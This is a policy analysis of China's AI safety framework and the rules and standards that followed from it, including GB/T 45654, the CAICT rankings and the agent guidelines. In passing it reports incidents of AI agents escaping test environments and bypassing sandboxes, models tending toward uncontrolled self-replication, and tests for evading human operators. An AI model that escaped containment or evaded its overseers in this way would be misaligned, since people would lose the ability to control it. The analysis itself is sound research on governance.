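Chinese experts who explained version 2.0 to domestic readers emphasised extreme risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted them among the most important updates. In the translation by Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that the framework had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, citing AI-made weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun wrote that the framework should protect national security, social stability and, as China Daily reports, the long-term survival of humanity.

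The regulator published that reading in Chinese, which is hard to explain as a message to foreigners. But writers of official explainers have an incentive to make a new document sound important, and Wang lists human survival beside two of the state's usual concerns without ranking them. The emphasis was also different a year later. In the interview excerpts on version 3.0 that China Daily published, Wen Yuheng discusses agents, robots and open-source supply chains but not loss of control.

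A ranking does exist elsewhere in the Chinese system. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, proposed setting priorities by the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China summarises the results:

| Risk | CAICT's reasoning | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms that current systems already cause | High severity, high likelihood | High |
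| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in very advanced AI | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Medium-low |

CAICT thus ranks loss of control below chatbots that leak data, but still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. CAICT also notes in its report that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

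This is the clearest evidence that a Chinese institution can take the risk seriously in principle and still rank it well below others. But the ranking depends on likelihood, and CAICT estimated that likelihood eight months before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Someone applying the same method today could rank the risk higher without changing any values.

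Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 weakened the argument that only experts cared. Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the English version quoted by MIRI, which sees the statement as a promising sign. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control of AI specifically. He had mentioned loss of control in January, but was referring to future technologies in general.

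Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生 and 衍生), the terms TC260 uses for the first and third classes of risk in the framework. The leadership and the drafters now share a vocabulary, though Xi's speechwriters did not necessarily take the terms from the committee.

Contributors to the forum disagree about how much to conclude from the wording. Arcesati thinks it could reflect a growing worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably. She also warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, and she is not sure that China's leaders share the international concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match human intentions. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches, and sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. In her account, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant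 problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she sees China as having a more immediate risk to manage and a reputation to build abroad. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

Reuters's reporting that September is also mixed. In the Straits Times version, the authorities regard AI escaping human oversight as serious enough to plan for. According to the summary of the Channel NewsAsia version, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a "powerful but governable technology". The two statements are consistent, because officials can plan for a danger they expect to manage, but "fear" would be a strong word for that attitude.

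The strongest language so far came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts the journal's warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is much closer to the alignment concern that Arcesati found missing in July. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet.

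There are reasons to doubt this evidence too. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) can also mean a "burst" of intelligence, without the runaway process that the English term implies. *Qiushi* published the article three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so a diplomatic motive is possible, although a Party journal is an odd place to address Americans. The article also does not call for AI development to slow down, even though it discusses human survival.

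## Has the framework led to rules on catastrophic risk, or mainly on content and security?

So far, the framework has led mainly to rules on content and security. The firmest obligations on Chinese AI companies concern what their models output, how they label that output, whose data they use and how they treat children. Weapons and loss of control appear mostly in plans, reports and guidelines. This matters because analysts who disagree about the framework's sincerity mostly judge it by whether officials turn it into rules. Sheehan and Singer expect standards to follow from it, while Patrick Zhang of Geopolitechs thought the CAC was in no hurry to issue binding rules.

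### How a risk in the framework becomes a rule

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from voluntary standards to binding regulations. A risk named in the framework can move up through these layers. TC260 plans the standards it thinks China needs, then recruits companies, universities and agencies to write each one. The result is often a "recommended" national standard, marked GB/T, which companies may in principle ignore. But a regulator can in effect require compliance by asking for proof of it when a company registers a model. Regulations, which come from the CAC and other ministries, bind companies directly.

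Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does, and the rules on companion chatbots suggest that it can. Version 2.0 raised emotional dependence on human-like AI in September 2025. The CAC had draft rules out by December, and companies had to comply with the final ones from 15 July 2026, ten months after Version 2.0. The framework may not have caused the rules, since both could reflect the concerns of the CAC, which guided the framework and issued the rules.

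The final rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Other provisions are weaker than in the draft, which had required "manual take-over" in high-risk situations, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts. The final text asks for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia says the changes removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. The framework's own calls for human control are not binding, so they have not gone through that kind of bargaining.

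China has no general AI law that could impose such duties instead. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but AI Safety in China found that the article created no new obligations for developers. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times.

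### The standards plan and what came of it

TC260's draft standards plan of January 2025 included catastrophic risk. Concordia AI counted 24 current and future standards in it (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Some dealt with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and the committee planned others on loss of control, alignment and agents. One proposal, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was meant to address loss of control, though Concordia could not tell whether anyone was working on it. In March the industry ministry's standards committee published a draft guide that covered interpretability and agent safety and allowed two to three years to finish the work, but neither it nor TC260's plan binds developers.

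Rules on labelling came first, and providers must follow both the national regulations and the finished standards. These rules help people recognise fake videos, but they have little effect on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The standard on risk grading could matter more. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard, though the invitation itself created no binding rules. Because the grade depends partly on a system's level of intelligence, regulators could eventually use it to put stricter duties on the most capable models.

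TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 divide AI incidents into three types and four severity levels. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, "especially major", and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the next, "major". Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills and be ready to suspend a service or retrain a model. A model that copied itself onto outside servers would not fit neatly into any of the three types, although a company might report it as a cyberattack. As practice guidelines, they carry less weight than a regulation, but Concordia reads them as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents.

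### What a chatbot provider has to test for

GB/T 45654-2025 is the central technical document for companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped write it, along with CNCERT-CC, which led the drafting of version 2.0 of the framework.

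The standard's origins predate the framework: it grew out of a TC260 technical document of February 2024 and a draft that May. It is still a fair test of the framework's influence, because the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the first-listed drafting organisation, published a commentary on version 1.0 that called for standards to implement it. Concordia AI reports that the commentary gave safety requirements for generative AI services as an example.

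An appendix lists 31 risks, and providers need a bank of test questions that covers all of them.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
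| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |
| CBRN weapons or loss of control | 0 | | |

All 31 risks in the standard's appendix are risks of training data or generated content, as the appendix's title indicates. The category that includes political content, which contains eight of the risks, gets the closest attention. Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of those eight risks. A provider could file a question about nerve agents under terrorism or danger to another person's health, but the list doesn't require one. The standard also has some ordinary security requirements, such as regular checks for backdoors in the model.

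A model passes if at least 90 per cent of its sampled output contains none of the 31 risks. That threshold is workable for offensive or inaccurate text, but it would be an odd one for instructions on making a pathogen, because a single good answer to the wrong person might be enough to cause serious harm. Adding weapons to the list would therefore be only a start. Loss of control would need a different kind of test, one that examines a model's actions rather than its text.

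The technical document that preceded the standard referred to deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China reports that this reference was removed from the draft national standard and never restored. The deletion predates the framework, so it is not evidence that officials disregarded the framework. But officials issued the final standard seven months after version 1.0 of the framework had listed both weapons and loss of control, and the standard's list of 31 risks still included neither.

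GB/T 45654 is formally a recommendation, but Concordia calls it a de facto requirement because providers must submit their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they register. CSET's translators are less sure about the stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" in the Chinese industry and how quickly companies release new models.

### Agents and loss of control in 2026

In May 2026, the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer to the framework's passages on human control. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and developers should get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour.

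Chinese officials use *shikong* broadly, so "operational loss of control" could describe either an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that evades its operators. The same safeguards would help in both cases, unless the agent can get around them. Reuters, whose report the newspaper carried, writes that the guidelines "require" developers to make these improvements, but it mentions no penalty for ignoring them. The guidelines look weaker than the companion-chatbot rules but stronger than the framework.

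TC260 had done some of the preparatory work that spring in a 90-page report on agents. The report maps 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years, but it imposes no duties. Most of the threats are near-term and operational, such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI sees "some concern about loss of human control" in the measures on limiting an agent's autonomy and intervening in its operation. Concordia joined TC260's new working group on AI safety at about the same time, so it is not a detached observer.

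The regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI-assisted biology, which Concordia reported in Brief 28 in September, are also non-binding. They may still lead to more systematic governance. Concordia sees the TC260 report as a move in that direction from the ad hoc warnings that Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued earlier in 2026 about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent.

Other official work in 2026 continued to address familiar problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort to build a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (answers that a model makes up).

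### Have Chinese models become safer?

Analysts can look for the framework's effect in the behaviour of models as well as in rules. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models from Chinese and foreign developers and gives them a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The baseline comes from 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in one year the highest risk index of any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, spiked early and then fell in some areas, including cyberattacks.

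Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to the headline in AI Safety in China. An August update reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the tests, since Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July. Some may also come from more capable models, which can be riskier even when their safeguards are no worse.

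The results are consistent with the framework having done little about loss of control, but they do not prove it. The 2026 trends cover developers in several countries, most of whom have no reason to follow Chinese guidance, and the first-quarter report came out only eight months after version 2.0. The improvement on misuse is just as hard to attribute to the framework, because companies have their own commercial and legal reasons to stop their models from helping criminals.

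In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a sandbox, or sealed test environment, during testing at the British AI Security Institute. Version 3.0 of the framework, released a month later, describes this behaviour, but a model could bypass a sandbox and still meet every content threshold in the standard GB/T 45654.

Some Chinese developers do more than the standards require. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a third-party evaluation of one of its models, which Chinese standards permit but do not require. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. "Systemic risk" is also the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most powerful models, so European law may have motivated the assessment as much as anything from TC260.

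### Are frontier standards late everywhere?

A defender of China's record can reply that no country has good rules on catastrophic risk, because nobody yet has reliable tests. Sheehan and Singer say the science of measuring AI safety is immature worldwide, including in China. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began setting up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete".

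Companies outside China have mostly written their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, endorsed similar safety commitments. CAICT asked them to report on how they were carrying out the commitments, but it cannot enforce them.

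The reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects a finished Chinese standard on loss of control. Chinese researchers do test for this risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses a range of frontier risks, and an earlier study from the same laboratory found that over half of 21 models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication" in its scenarios. But it is difficult to turn such a result into a pass mark for every developer, and a bad pass mark could give false comfort.

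Immature testing methods are a less persuasive explanation for the simpler omissions. A company does not need a mature test to report that an agent has escaped its sandbox, so the emergency guidelines could have included such incidents. GB/T 45654 already requires providers to filter training data with keywords and classifiers, so it could have included TC260's 2024 recommendation to keep weapons data out of training sets without any new science. Chinese agencies may handle weapons knowledge out of public view, as the Americans do with part of their cyber testing, but there is no sign of this in the published rules.

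Legal deadlines also seem to encourage developers to publish fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did so as American and European compliance dates approached, though the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Chinese developers face strict content requirements at home but no comparable public deadline on catastrophic risk.

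### What foreign governments could do about it

Sheehan and Singer argue that Chinese standards will affect people well beyond China because so much AI development happens there. Other governments therefore have a reason to care about what the standards leave out, whatever they think of the motives behind the framework.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information that helps both do this better. Sheehan thinks a mutually binding, enforceable agreement is probably impossible for now. In his view, the most useful information to exchange would be how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator. GB/T 45654 lacks these tests, and Sheehan notes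 that technical research on frontier safety is a newer field in China than in the United States.

Sheehan accepts that a method of testing for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it, so he would share a technique only if it improves safety much more than capability. His example is a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If even that seems too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

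In Sheehan's experience, talking with the other side often reveals whether it has put serious thought and effort into a risk. He treats this as useful evidence but no guarantee of action, and he does not ask American officials to trust Chinese assurances. An American official could start from the published standards and ask what has become of the planned ones on loss of control. Sheehan also thinks Washington could learn from how China registers and tests models without copying its controls on speech.

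Sheehan opposes loosening chip export controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If looser controls are all Chinese officials want, he writes, "we should walk away". He concedes that the approach may be too modest if the technology advances quickly.

It is also unclear whom to talk to. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation. It describes a similar problem in China, where the CAC is one of at least eight bodies involved, including the army and the ministries of industry, science and state security. A foreign government could reach an understanding with the Foreign Ministry, which leads on AI diplomacy, and still have no influence on the committee that writes the tests.
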